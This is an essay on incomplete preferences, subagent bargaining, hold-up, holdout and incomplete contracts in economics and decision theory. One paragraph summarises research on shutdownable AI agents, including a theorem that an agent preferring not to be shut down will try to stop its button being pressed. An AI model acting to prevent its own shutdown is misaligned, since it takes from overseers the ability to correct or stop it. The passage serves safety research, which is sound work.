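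Francis and Gustafsson defend a different principle, stochastic dominance, which depends only on the probabilities of the results. It requires the agent to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of results it likes more. They apply it to a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. The first makes someone a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails, while the second swaps the careers and adds a dollar either way. Someone who doesn't rank the two careers, even with the extra dollar, knows in advance that they won't prefer the second gamble's result, however the coin lands. Francis and Gustafsson think they should prefer the second gamble anyway, because the gains and losses in fulfilment cancel out across the two sides of the coin and the extra dollar remains.

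The pizza deal has the same structure. Whichever pizza John and David start with, the pair has no preference between vetoing the swap and allowing it. But allowing both swaps replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged, so a single agent that obeys stochastic dominance would prefer to allow them. The Caprice Rule also recovers this gain, provided the agent considers all the evening's offers before it begins.

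Thornley therefore poses a dilemma for the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. If the agent foresees the trades, it can avoid dominated plans while keeping the gaps in its preferences. If it doesn't foresee them, it won't know that it missed A+, so it is under no pressure to change its preferences. It has missed a gain only in the sense that anyone who didn't buy the winning lottery ticket has. The remaining case is a far-sighted designer who sets a short-sighted agent's preferences, and Thornley argues that a commitment may not help even there.

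Suppose the designer expects the agent to face one of two pumps, each with probability 0.5. In both, the agent first chooses between A and B. In the A+ pump, if it chooses B, it is later offered A+. In the B+ pump, if it chooses A, it is later offered B+, a slightly better version of B. An agent that chooses A with probability *p* ends up with a dominated result with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). This is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so committing the agent to A or to B doesn't change it. If the A+ pump has probability 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4, always choosing B lowers the probability of a dominated result to 0.4, and only foresight can lower it further.

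The example weakens the case for commitment less than it seems to, because the agent also makes a second choice. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between A and B, and the improvement is the same small sum of money in both pumps. If it tosses a coin again at the second choice, it will sometimes decline the improved career. If it instead commits to always accepting the improved career, it can expect to love its work just as much and have more money. The chance of a dominated result is still 0.5, but the agent is better off on both of its utility functions. An agent that takes A+ over B and B+ over A, but tosses a coin between A and B, behaves as though A and B were equally good. A designer can therefore still have a reason to close this gap.

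### Whether the gaps close by themselves

Critics also suspect that such rules gradually complete an agent's preferences. Each choice restricts later ones, so after enough choices the agent might act exactly like one that ranks every option. Petersen calls this trammelling.

Petersen's defence begins by distinguishing what an agent may choose, must choose and does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might set off towards the hay. We can predict where it will end up, but its preferences didn't require it to go that way. Thornley gives an example of behaviour that no complete ranking would produce. An agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+, which is better than B. An agent with complete preferences that willingly made the first two swaps would have to find A and B equally good, so it would want B+.

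Petersen holds that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows which choices lie ahead or has probabilities for them, since the agent then avoids only plans that were already unacceptable at the start. This argument is conceptual, as Petersen says, and sceptics may not accept it. The theorems concern agents that believe they have finished choosing and then discover more choices. Some trammelling is possible here, but only if those choices involve new outcomes. For example, an agent that chose B over A, expecting no further choices, will reliably refuse a surprise offer of A−, although it doesn't rank A− against B.

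Petersen proves a limit on this effect. If the outcomes divide neatly into classes, so that the agent ranks all the outcomes within each class but none across classes, then it stays free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, however many surprises it meets. In the career example, accountancy is one class and music is another, so the agent can always choose between the best accountancy career and the best music career. The proof also assumes that chance plays no part in the choices.

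Wentworth doesn't think this answers the worry. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the trammelling has just happened all at once. He cares about revealed preferences, the ones an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. Petersen replies that an observer who inferred a complete ranking would make bad predictions. If an agent picks either A+ or B when A is also available, an observer might conclude that it finds A+ and B equally good, and so expect it always to pick B+ over A+. But an agent with a gap might pick either. Both have a point, since Wentworth is describing how the agent behaves while it carries out one plan and Petersen is describing what it would do in a new situation.

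The dispute matters for a proposal about artificial agents that might resist being shut down. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley suggests training them to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would work hard to do well however long it runs, without preferring any particular length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents and language models towards this by penalising them for repeatedly choosing the same length, which encourages them to vary it at random. If the agent came to prefer some lengths to others, it could again have a reason to interfere with its off switch. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) explains this concern with a theorem of Thornley's. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers a prospect in which nobody presses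 its shutdown button to one in which somebody does will reliably try to prevent the pressing. Thorstad doubts that the theorem shows shutdown to be difficult in the cases where it would matter most, and argues that technical solutions of this kind greatly reduce performance.

Thornley admits one serious limitation, which is that an agent with gaps in its preferences may not mind if they close, even if nothing forces them to. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because with different ones they would make choices they now dislike. But if an agent that doesn't rank A against B came to prefer A, it would start choosing A every time, and it has no objection to that now.

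Wentworth wanted a worked case in which useful offers arrive only by chance and the agent can commit beforehand. The pizza deal can serve as that case if we replace David and John with one person who judges pizzas by both of their utilities. This person prefers one plan to another only if it does at least as well on both utilities and better on one.

| Plan | Average by David's utilities | Average by John's utilities |
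|---|---|---|
| Never swap | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always swap | 2.5 | 2 |
| Swap only mushroom for anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Swap only anchovy for pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The Caprice Rule rules out only the plan of never swapping, and leaves three plans that correspond to three different rankings of the toppings. This favours Petersen, because the rule doesn't tell the person which ranking to adopt. But if the person picks among the three by rolling a die, their expected utility is about 2.33 by David's utilities and 1.83 by John's, while deciding to swap every time would give 2.5 and 2. A person who thinks about how they choose, as well as what they choose, would therefore do better to settle on always swapping, which follows the ranking in John and David's contract. Petersen could answer that an arbitrary choice need not be random, and that someone who picks one of the other plans has not chosen a dominated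 plan. Thornley could less easily give this answer, because he treats random choice as the sign of a preferential gap.

### A tie for one person, a loss for one member

This person can easily keep to whichever of the three plans they adopt, because they never have to take a pizza they like less than the one they have. If they plan always to swap, they accept anchovy on mushroom nights and pepperoni on anchovy nights, and they don't rank either pizza against the one it replaces. They do need to remember the plan. If they decided afresh each night, they might keep mushroom on some nights and anchovy on others, and do no better than if they never swapped. But remembering the plan is enough, because no part of them stands to gain by abandoning it.

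John and David can choose among the same four plans, but they can't rely on memory. On a mushroom night, the pair has no preference only because its members disagree, and John can veto the swap that would hurt him. If John keeps his promise and David breaks his, the pair swaps only mushroom for anchovy. One person could legitimately choose that plan, but in the pair it leaves John worse off than if he had never made a deal.

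In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen stresses the difference between a group of subagents and a single agent with incomplete preferences. Wentworth suggests that wherever subagents would trade, a single agent with the same preferences would commit itself in advance. This correspondence holds for adopting the plan, since always swapping is better than never swapping on both sets of utilities. It fails when the plan has to be carried out, because only the group contains a subagent that would prefer not to do so.

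A person torn between accountancy and music who gives up music also loses work they would love, and that may be a loss to a part of them. But a love of music cannot break an agreement unless it can act by itself. An agreement needs to be enforced against a subagent that can get its own way at the moment it is due to lose. A mind faces the committee's problem if its competing desires can do that, but not if they only enter into a single judgment. It may be impossible to tell from the mind's choices which is the case until a plan goes against one of its parts.

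This means that the enforcement problem remains for committees, where Wentworth and Lorell's argument seems most natural. A single agent can get the same gains without a contract, though it may still find reasons to fill some of the gaps in its preferences.

Thornley and Petersen have not shown that a committee can do without contracts. Its members could agree to follow the Caprice Rule, but each would have to promise not to use a veto when the chosen plan went against them. On a mushroom night, John would have the same reason to break that promise as to break the original one.

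## Hold-up and holdout

John and David's deal is at risk because either of them could break a promise. Other deals fail even though nobody breaks a promise, because someone has to commit resources before the parties have agreed how to share the gain. In a hold-up, which needs only two parties, one has already invested in a joint plan, and another, whose help it still needs, uses that need to demand a larger share. In a holdout, a party whose consent the plan requires delays giving it to extract more. A holdout usually involves several parties and depends on the order in which they sign.

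### Squeezing a partner who has already paid

Suppose one subagent can spend 6 to create something worth 10, but only if a second subagent later cooperates, which costs the second nothing. The numbers are amounts of something both value equally, such as money. The first subagent can't recover the 6 once it's spent, so the two bargain over the full 10. If they split it evenly, the first receives 5 and loses 1 overall. It can foresee this, so it doesn't invest, and the pair miss out on a gain of 4.

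They could instead agree beforehand that the investor will get 8 and its partner 2, so that each gains 2. Any share for the investor between 6 and 10 would give both a gain. But the agreement has to be enforceable, because once the investor has paid, the partner would rather reopen the bargaining and get 5. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) identify conditions under which a simple fixed-price contract is enough, provided courts apply the standard remedies for breach.

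*Holdups and Holdouts* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) gives the general rule. Let *V* be the value of the finished project, *x* the investment and *C* the partner's cost of cooperating. The project is worthwhile if *V* is greater than *C* + *x*. If the two bargain only after the investment, the partner's price is halfway between *C* and *V*, and the investor breaks even only if *V* is at least *C* + 2*x*, which is 12 in the example. If they bargain before the investment, the partner's price is (*V* − *x* + *C*)/2, which is 2 in the example.

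When the investor can choose how much to spend, hold-up may shrink a project instead of preventing it. An investor who keeps half of any extra value will stop investing once another pound would add less than two pounds of value. This result depends on the investor spending once and then bargaining. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (Che and Sákovics 2004), the parties can keep investing until they agree on terms, and if they are patient enough, they need not underinvest.

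The investor is exposed because its investment is relationship-specific, meaning it is worth more with this partner than with anyone else. The classic account is Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, although they credit earlier work by Oliver Williamson and by Victor Goldberg, who was already using the term "hold up" in 1976. In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, of which $1,500 covers running the press and $4,000 covers buying it. Another publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment almost to $3,500 because the owner has no better offer, so the owner risks losing nearly $2,000 a day.

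The press owner could also invent breakdowns and ask the publisher for more money, because a newspaper can't wait while it looks for another printer. Both sides may then spend money to protect themselves, for example by keeping spare presses or avoiding specialised equipment. Klein and colleagues argue that when enough money is at risk, it becomes cheaper for one firm to own both businesses than to write and enforce a contract between them.

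### Hold-ups under a written contract

Experienced firms know about this danger, so it is puzzling that they are ever held up. Klein addresses this puzzle in *Why Hold-Ups Occur* (1996), which Bolton (2019) excerpts in *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts*. Nobody sensible builds a house on land rented for only a short time, because the landowner could later raise the rent by as much as it would cost to move the house. Klein thinks that the usual explanations, naivety and deceit, rarely account for hold-ups between large firms.

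His own explanation is that firms knowingly sign incomplete contracts. Anticipating every possible event is expensive, and much of the effort goes into gaining an advantage over the other side. Adding more terms also creates a risk, because if circumstances change, one party can insist on the letter of a term that no longer serves its purpose. Normally the prospect of losing future business and a good reputation restrains both sides. A hold-up occurs when an unexpected change makes the gain from exploiting the other party larger than that loss.

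Klein's main example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. In 1919 GM agreed to buy substantially all its bodies from Fisher for ten years, so it couldn't threaten to go elsewhere after Fisher had expanded its factories. To stop Fisher from exploiting this commitment, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. GM also bought 60 percent of Fisher's shares, though for the first five years a voting trust kept it from using them to control the company. GM acquired the rest in 1926.

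According to the 1978 article, Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's assembly plants, and by 1924 GM found the relationship intolerable. In 1996 Klein added that Fisher had deliberately chosen distant sites and inefficient, labour-intensive methods, because every extra dollar of cost earned it another 17.6 cents. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found that the body plants Fisher built for GM between 1922 and 1925 stood near GM's own plants, in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint, Lansing and elsewhere. He also thought it implausible that the Fisher brothers would have cheated GM while holding some of its most senior positions, and concluded that there was no evidence of a hold-up.

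Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepts that the new plants were in the right places but maintains that a hold-up took place in 1922. GM had asked for smaller plants beside its assembly lines, a request the contract had not anticipated. Fisher was reluctant, and GM ended up paying for about half of the plants. The price formula stayed the same, so Fisher now earned its margin on less capital. On Klein's account, Fisher threatened not to build the plants, and the hold-up was the better terms it won by agreeing to build them. He expects two well-informed firms to reach such a settlement without much waste, so well-placed plants are no evidence against a hold-up.

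The location of the plants refutes the original story but can't settle this one, since either a hold-up or a fair negotiation could have put them there. Who was supposed to pay matters more, and Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, points out that the contract didn't specify this. Brooks was Coase's research assistant, so he isn't neutral, but he draws on records from the time. The minutes of a July 1922 meeting record an agreement that it would be better for GM to own the plants and lease them to Fisher. Fisher also had other customers, whom it could serve more easily from its large plants, and the contract allowed GM to go elsewhere if Fisher couldn't meet GM's orders. In an exchange summarised in Organizations and Markets' *GM-Fisher* (2008), Goldberg argues that the contract was legally unenforceable, and Klein replies that both firms treated it as binding.

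An ordinary negotiation over an unforeseen cost therefore seems more likely than a hold-up. This doesn't refute the theory, which has other evidence in its favour. Firms integrate more often when relationship-specific investments are larger, and Klein cites the economist Michael Whinston, who counts this finding among the great successes of his field. But firms can also solve the problem without integrating. Coase describes A. O. Smith, which made car frames with equipment largely specialised for GM and worked harmoniously with GM for decades.

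Businessmen told Coase in 1932 that a customer could buy the specialised equipment, even if it stood in the supplier's factory. Similarly, if the two subagents each contribute 3 of the 6 at the start and split the 10 evenly, each gains 2, and they need not agree on a price beforehand.

### Waiting to be the last to sign

Now suppose a subagent has a plan worth 12 that needs the consent of four others, and consenting costs each of them 2. The costs come to 8, so the plan would produce a net gain of 4. The planner negotiates with the four one at a time, can't recover earlier payments, and splits the remaining gain evenly in each negotiation.

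| Consent | What the plan is still worth to the planner | Price of consent | Left for earlier consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1.5 | At least 2 | Nothing |

The calculation works backward from the last holder. At that point, what the planner has already paid no longer matters. The last holder's consent creates 12 at a cost of 2, so the holder gets its 2 back plus half of the remaining 10, which leaves the planner with 5. The second-to-last holder is therefore bargaining over a plan worth only 5 and, by the same split, gets 3.5. The remaining 1.5 won't cover the cost of the holder before that, so the planner never approaches anyone.

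With *n* holders who each have a cost of *c*, the plan must be worth at least (2ⁿ − 1)*c*. For the four holders here that is 30, even though their costs total only 8, and each additional holder more than doubles the figure. Miceli and Segerson analyse a developer who needs two neighbouring plots of land, and show that holdout and hold-up have a common source, because the money paid for the first plot is an investment that exposes the developer to hold-up by the second seller.

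The remedies differ, however. Bargaining before any investment prevents a hold-up by a single partner, but several holders can still hold out if they bargain one after another. The 1970 case *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* involved both problems. Residents asked a court to close a cement plant because of its noise and dust. Closing it would have meant losing 300 jobs and more than $45 million in assets, while the estimated harm to the residents was $185,000. With a right to close the plant, even one resident could have demanded far more than the harm was worth, and several could each have waited to settle last. The court made the company pay damages and let the plant keep running.

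Since the last holder receives the most, each holder has a reason to let the others go first. In *A model of seller holdout*, Menezes and Pitchford (2004) study sellers who can skip the first round of negotiations. They find that holdout requires complementarity, meaning the pieces are worth more together than separately, and that stronger complementarity makes holdout more likely and increases the losses it causes. A veto committee is an extreme case of complementarity, because a plan that needs four consents is worth nothing with only three.

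### Conditional offers and majority rule

The planner can avoid this by offering all four holders 2.5 each, with the payments and consents taking effect only once everyone has signed. It would pay 10 and keep 2, and each holder would gain 0.5. Nobody takes a risk by signing early. If the offer is final, a holder who refuses it gives up 0.5 and gains nothing.

If the offer isn't final, the last holder can still ask for more. The planner owes the other three 7.5, which leaves 4.5, and an even split of the gain gives the last holder 3.25 and the planner 1.25. The plan survives because the planner hasn't yet lost anything, but holders again gain by being last. The planner could remove this advantage by promising every holder the highest price that any of them receives.

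According to Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2012), holdout is severe if the buyer bargains in secret or has no alternative to the deal. Open bargaining largely resolves the problem if the buyer has an alternative.

The planner also needs to know what consent costs each holder. Suppose each holder's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and only the holder knows which. To be sure that all four consent, the planner would have to offer 16 in total for a plan worth 12. It can offer at most 3 each without a loss, and all four would accept that only one time in sixteen. *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* argues that no mechanism that fully respects sellers' property rights can alleviate the problem.

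The committee could instead abolish the vetoes and let any three of the four holders approve the plan, so that no single holder is indispensable. *Collective hold-up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2023) models a leader who meets the members of a group one by one and needs a certain number of them to agree. If the members dictate the terms, the last one needed can take nearly all of the leader's gain, so the others hold back. This causes delay when the leader has much more at stake than they do, and the delay gets worse as the required majority grows. If the leader dictates the terms, there is no delay. The members can even be better off this way, as long as the leader doesn't need all of them.

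But majority rule also lets through plans that should fail. If a plan is worth only 7, the planner can pay three holders 2.1 each and keep 0.7, while the fourth loses 2. The committee as a whole is worse off by 1, and a veto would have prevented this. In *Kelo v. City of New London*, the US Supreme Court allowed a city to take the homes of a few owners who had refused to sell for a redevelopment project. The project was never built, so the forced sales didn't produce the gain meant to justify them.

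A committee can also override a veto and compensate its holder, as the court did in *Boomer*. If every holder must receive 2, the plan worth 12 goes ahead and the plan worth 7 does not. This requires someone who can estimate the holders' costs reasonably well and compel the planner to pay.

### Inside an organisation or a mind

Organisations can suffer from both hold-up and holdout. A research department might spend months on a product that only the sales department can bring to customers, then find that sales wants most of the credit and next year's budget. A product that needs approval from the legal, finance and safety departments may stall because each wants to be the last to approve it.

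Putting everyone in the same firm doesn't necessarily prevent hold-up. Ownership gives a firm residual control, the right to decide whatever its contracts leave open, but not control over whether people stay. According to Brooks's summary, Freeland's *Creating Holdup Through Vertical Integration* argues that the Fisher brothers of Fisher Body did not hold up GM before 1926 but did so later, as its employees. In 1934 William du Pont described their threat to leave together as "almost a hold up".

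A mind made of subagents might have similar problems. Suppose an ambitious part of a person has driven them through years of medical training, and they need one more year without free evenings to qualify. A part that cares about leisure could demand more in return for that year than it could have when the training began. A plan to move abroad might need the agreement of parts that care about family, comfort and money, and the most reluctant part might get the largest concession.

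The comparison with firms is weaker here because the parts of a mind can't leave. A part can refuse to cooperate, but it can't take its cooperation to someone else. The investor is still exposed to hold-up, because it has no other partner either. In the first example, the subagents split the 10 evenly because both get nothing further if they fail to agree. But parts that can't leave will have to deal with each other again, so one that takes advantage of another today may be worse off for it later.

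Parts that share a body or a budget also share many of their losses. If the 6 comes out of a common stock of energy, and its loss hurts both parts equally, each bears 3. An even split of the 10 then leaves both better off, so hold-up does not arise. Sharing reduces holdout less. If the planner and the four holders own a common fund in equal shares, a holder who demands an extra 1 pays 0.2 of it and still gains 0.8.

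A common fund makes compensation harder, though. One firm can pay another in money that the second firm then owns. A person's love of leisure can't own money, so the person can compensate it only by spending time or money on leisure, often after it has conceded. The conditional offer to four veto holders then becomes a set of promises about what the person will do later, when the other parts may no longer want to keep them.

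## Contracts that cannot cover every case

John and David could write a complete contract because only two swaps could ever come up. Most subagents can't so easily list every situation they might face, so their deals will be incomplete contracts, whose terms do not settle what happens in every case that matters.

### Where the gaps come from

Economists usually give three reasons for gaps in contracts. The parties may fail to foresee a case, such as the pizzeria adding a topping that neither friend has tasted. They may foresee it but find it too much work to describe. With forty toppings there are 1,560 possible swaps between single-topping pizzas, and the right response to each might depend on what the friends ate the day before. Or a term may depend on a fact that both parties can see but no enforcer can verify. John might promise to accept anchovy unless he feels sick. David knows him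 well enough to tell whether he does, but a judge doesn't and so can't enforce the term.

A contract can also cover a case clearly but badly. *More Is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2024) uses a distinction that the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner drew in 1992. Some contracts leave the parties without instructions, for example by setting a delivery date but no consequence for missing it. Others give one instruction for every case when the parties would have wanted several. Under "Always accept the anchovy", it is clear what John must do when he is sick, but the friends would have chosen something else for that case.

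Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because courts and customs supply the missing terms. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) makes this point and treats the objective a designer gives an AI system as an incomplete contract. The objective rewards what the designer thought to include, and the paper suggests that the system would need something like those customs to fill in the rest.

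### Leaving a gap on purpose

Some gaps in contracts are hard to explain by cost or lack of foresight. Contracts rarely tie wages to an industry's share prices or unemployment rate, though both are public and tying pay to them might prevent layoffs. Few contracts had a pandemic clause in 2020, which was understandable, but Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart know of no evidence that firms have rushed to add one since.

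People may sometimes leave a case out of a contract because raising it would reveal something about their intentions. Someone who proposes a low penalty for breaking the contract, for example, may seem to be planning to break it. But such fears normally distort a term rather than remove it. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart suggest that people may also leave a case out because a term agreed for it would change what they feel entitled to in other cases.

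Suppose a buyer has ordered a basic product and may later need an extra part. Both parties think they should split any gain evenly. If the part turns out to cost the seller 40 and be worth 50 to the buyer, both consider 45 a fair price and settle immediately.

Now suppose their contract had also set a price of 9 for the part in another event that a court could verify. In that event, the part either costs 6 and is worth 10, or costs 8 and is worth 12. The contract still doesn't cover the 40-and-50 case, but when that case arises, each party now has a precedent to cite.

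| | Precedent cited | Seller's profit there | Plus half of the extra gain | Price claimed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Cost 6, value 10 | 3 | 3 | 46 |
| Buyer | Cost 8, value 12 | 1 | 3 | 44 |

The gain is 10 instead of 4, so both add half of the extra 6 to the seller's earlier profit. Both still believe in even splits, but at a price of 45, each feels short-changed by 1. In the model, aggrieved parties do only what the contract strictly requires, which hurts the other side. The clause therefore causes a dispute and prevents none, since the parties would have agreed on a price in that event without it.

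If each party already claims nearly the whole gain, the clause is worth having because it prevents a quarrel in the event it covers, and the extra precedent can hardly make their quarrel elsewhere worse. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart therefore expect strangers to write fuller contracts than old partners. They admit they can't say with much confidence what makes people's views of a fair split similar in practice, so the prediction is hard to test.

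Parts of a mind could behave like the aggrieved parties. If a person's ambitious part wins an agreement to study for two hours every evening, a resentful part might let the person sit at the desk for that time and learn nothing. More detailed rules about studying could make this worse by giving the parts more to argue about.

### Who decides when the terms run out

Whatever causes a gap in a contract, someone has to decide what to do when a case falls into it. From 1986 onwards, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership around who has the right to make that decision, which is called residual control. They argued that whoever holds it has a stronger position in later bargaining, and so has less to fear from investing.

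Suppose the subagent that can spend 6 to create something worth 10 can't agree with its partner in advance on how to use the result, because they don't yet know what it will be. They can only agree on who will decide. If the partner decides, the investor can do nothing with the result alone, so it would get 5, as before, and it doesn't invest. If the investor decides and could get 8 from the result without help, the partner's cooperation adds only 2. The investor would get 8 plus half of that 2, or 9, so it invests.

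In general, if the investor could get *w* alone, it ends up with *w* + (10 − *w*)/2, or 5 + *w*/2. This is more than 6 whenever *w* is more than 2, so even a fairly poor fallback is enough. The investor doesn't have to use the fallback, because the two still cooperate and produce 10. Control matters only because it affects what each would have if their talks failed.

The investor should not always have control, because often both parties have something to invest. Suppose the partner can spend 2 to add 3 to the joint value, and could keep that 3 without the investor's help if the partner had control. The investor's fallback stays at 8.

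| Who has control | Does the investor spend 6? | Does the partner spend 2? | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Yes | No, because it would get only 1.5 of the extra 3 | 4 |
| Partner | No, because it would get only 5 | Yes | 1 |
| Neither, under a complete and enforced contract | Yes | Yes | 5 |

Here the investor should have control, because its investment adds more. But whoever has control, one worthwhile investment doesn't happen. In a person, for example, the part that controls the evenings can safely start a long course of training, while the part that wants friends has less reason to begin a friendship, because the first part could leave too little time for it.

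### Writing the contract in payoffs

Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory assumes that contracts have gaps. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, question whether that assumption is justified. In the usual models, the parties can't describe what will happen but can calculate what they will earn well enough to decide how much to invest. If they can do that, they could write a contract about payoffs now and fill in the physical details later.

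In their simplest example, a seller will supply a good that nobody can yet describe. The right good will be worth a known amount to the buyer, say 10, and any other good will be worth nothing. The contract lets the seller describe a good when the time comes, and the buyer can then accept it and pay 10, or reject it and pay nothing. The seller profits only by offering the right good, and an upfront payment can divide the profit however the parties like. If the seller must first invest 6, it will do so because it receives the full 10, even though the contract doesn't describe the good.

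This works only if the buyer's rejection is final. Otherwise, the buyer could reject the right good and then offer to renegotiate. The good would still be worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else, so an even split would give the seller 5, the same hold-up as without the contract.

When the value of the good is not known in advance, Maskin and Tirole use a more elaborate procedure. One party reports which options are possible and what each is worth to both parties. The other can challenge the report, and false reports and false challenges carry large fines. They prove that under fairly general conditions, parties who can commit not to renegotiate lose nothing by being unable to describe the future.

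The main condition is that the outcome the parties want must depend only on payoffs. Suppose that careful work turns a product blue and careless work turns it red, and that nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentioned colour could pay for careful work without exposing the worker to any risk. If nobody foresaw the colours, a later procedure based on payoffs can't distinguish them, because they don't affect anyone's payoff. Maskin and Tirole accept that such cases matter but point out that almost none of the models they criticise include them.

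Renegotiation is a bigger problem because the procedure makes a party whose challenge fails pay a fine to an outsider, and the two parties would rather cancel the contract and split the money. The party whose report was challenged would then gain from a failed challenge, so it might try to make even a justified challenge fail.

Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, present a model in which the parties might trade any of a large number of goods. One will turn out to be the right one, and the seller can invest to make it cheaper to produce. If the parties can commit not to renegotiate, a contract leads to the ideal investment. If they can't, and there are many possible goods, the best contract is hardly better than no contract. Ilya Segal reached a similar conclusion the same year.

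Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties should be able to prevent renegotiation. They could publicly register their contract with a clause that voids any later contract between them and lets whichever party reports it first collect a large penalty from the other. If they secretly signed a new deal, they would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, each tempted to inform on the other.

They also propose a solution for parties who renegotiate but dislike risk. If a challenge fails, the challenger pays the other party a fine of random size. The size can vary so much that the fine is worth nothing to the receiver but still heavily punishes the payer, so the receiver has no reason to defeat a justified challenge. But the proof allows payments of any size, and few real parties could make the largest ones.

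The dispute is more about why ownership matters than whether it does. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, calls the literature's insights about ownership valuable and objects only to some of its theoretical foundations. Both sides' results support the conclusion that being unable to describe the future does not make residual control important unless the parties also cannot stop themselves from renegotiating.

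Subagents often seem unable to rule out renegotiation. The parts of a mind have no public register and no outsider to whom they could pay a fine, and they can reopen any question at any time. Unless their structure prevents this, Hart and Moore's model fits them better than Maskin and Tirole's.

### Testing a contract that punishes lies

Procedures with challenges and fines are almost unknown in practice. To find out why, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested one on 348 students at the University of Melbourne in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018). The students could not renegotiate, which made conditions favorable for the procedure.

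A buyer and a seller trade a good that is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. Both know which, but a court couldn't verify it. The buyer announces a value and pays half of it, unless the seller challenges the announcement. If challenged, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and is offered the good at a new price, which is 75 if the announced value was 70 and 25 if it was 20. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 25 and nobody gets the good.

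When the good is worth 70, a buyer who chooses the better response to any challenge earns the following amounts.

| Buyer announces | Seller does not challenge | Seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (true) | 35 | −25 |
| 20 (false) | 60 | 20 |

A buyer caught lying should accept the new offer, because the good is worth 70 and the new price is only 25. The seller then gets 50, compared with 10 for leaving the lie unchallenged. An honest buyer should refuse to pay 75, so a seller who challenges a true report loses 25. Sellers should therefore challenge only lies. Buyers who expect this should tell the truth, because honesty earns them 35 and lying would earn them 20.

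The sellers behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, challenging 93.4 percent of lies and only 4.1 percent of truthful announcements of 70. Even so, buyers with a good worth 70 lied 30.8 percent of the time, and about a quarter were still lying in the last four of the ten rounds.

A follow-up with 90 people explains much of this. On average, buyers put the chance that a seller would challenge a truthful announcement of 70 at 30.4 percent, but the actual rate was 9.1 percent. They put the chance for a lie at 58.7 percent, but the actual rate was 85 percent. With the payoffs above, a buyer with these average beliefs expects to earn about 17 from telling the truth and 37 from lying. At the sellers' actual rates, telling the truth earns about 30 and lying 26. Habitual liars never discovered this because they never tried telling the truth. Most honest buyers also believed that lying would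 pay better, so many of them apparently told the truth because they preferred honesty, not because of the fines.

Aghion and colleagues also had the students play ten rounds in which each trader's information about the good was sometimes wrong. Buyers who had seen a sign of high value lied in 45.9 percent of cases when the error rate was 5 percent, and in 52.2 percent when it was 10 percent. In extra sessions, an error rate of 1 percent led to about as many lies as a rate of 5 percent.

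In theory, even a tiny error rate rules out an equilibrium in which everyone is always truthful. Suppose everyone were truthful, and a seller challenged a buyer who had seen a sign of low value and announced 20. The buyer would conclude that the seller had seen the opposite sign. Either sign could be wrong, so the buyer would expect the good to be worth 45 on average and would accept it at 25. But then a seller would gain by challenging honest announcements of 20 as well.

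A simpler version, in which sellers couldn't challenge an announcement of 70, cut lying by 15.6 percentage points when information was perfect. This confirms that fear of unfair challenges caused many of the lies. The simpler version works only in limited settings, roughly those where only one party's valuation is in doubt. Maskin suggested to the experimenters that people who design their own contract would talk it through first and trust each other's reasoning more. The students couldn't talk first, and each met a given partner at most once per set of ten rounds, so the experiment may understate what familiar partners could achieve. Subagents that know each other well might have fewer unfounded fears, but they would also need almost perfect knowledge of what each outcome is worth to the others.

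### Agreeing on how to decide

Subagents that can't list every case in advance can still agree on a procedure for deciding cases as they arise. They might give each subagent its own domain, vote, draw lots to choose who decides, or have one subagent divide what is available and another choose first. Any of these procedures can handle a case that no subagent foresaw when they made the agreement.

The alternatives are to agree on a full policy, with an action for every possible situation, or on one utility function for the whole.

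| What the subagents agree on | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A full policy | Can be efficient in every situation listed | Gives no answer in a new situation |
| A weighted sum of their utilities | Consistent choices, including in new situations | Inflexible, and relies on honest reports of utility |
| A procedure | Definite steps to follow in new situations | Parts may manipulate it, and its results are hard to predict |
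| A procedure in which honesty pays | The same, with little room for manipulation | Hard to design |

A weighted sum of the parts' utilities can be inflexible. Suppose two parts of an agent each want as much cake as possible, and each values every slice equally, however many it already has. If one part's utility has more weight, the sum is highest when that part gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same total, so the whole agent has no reason to prefer sharing.

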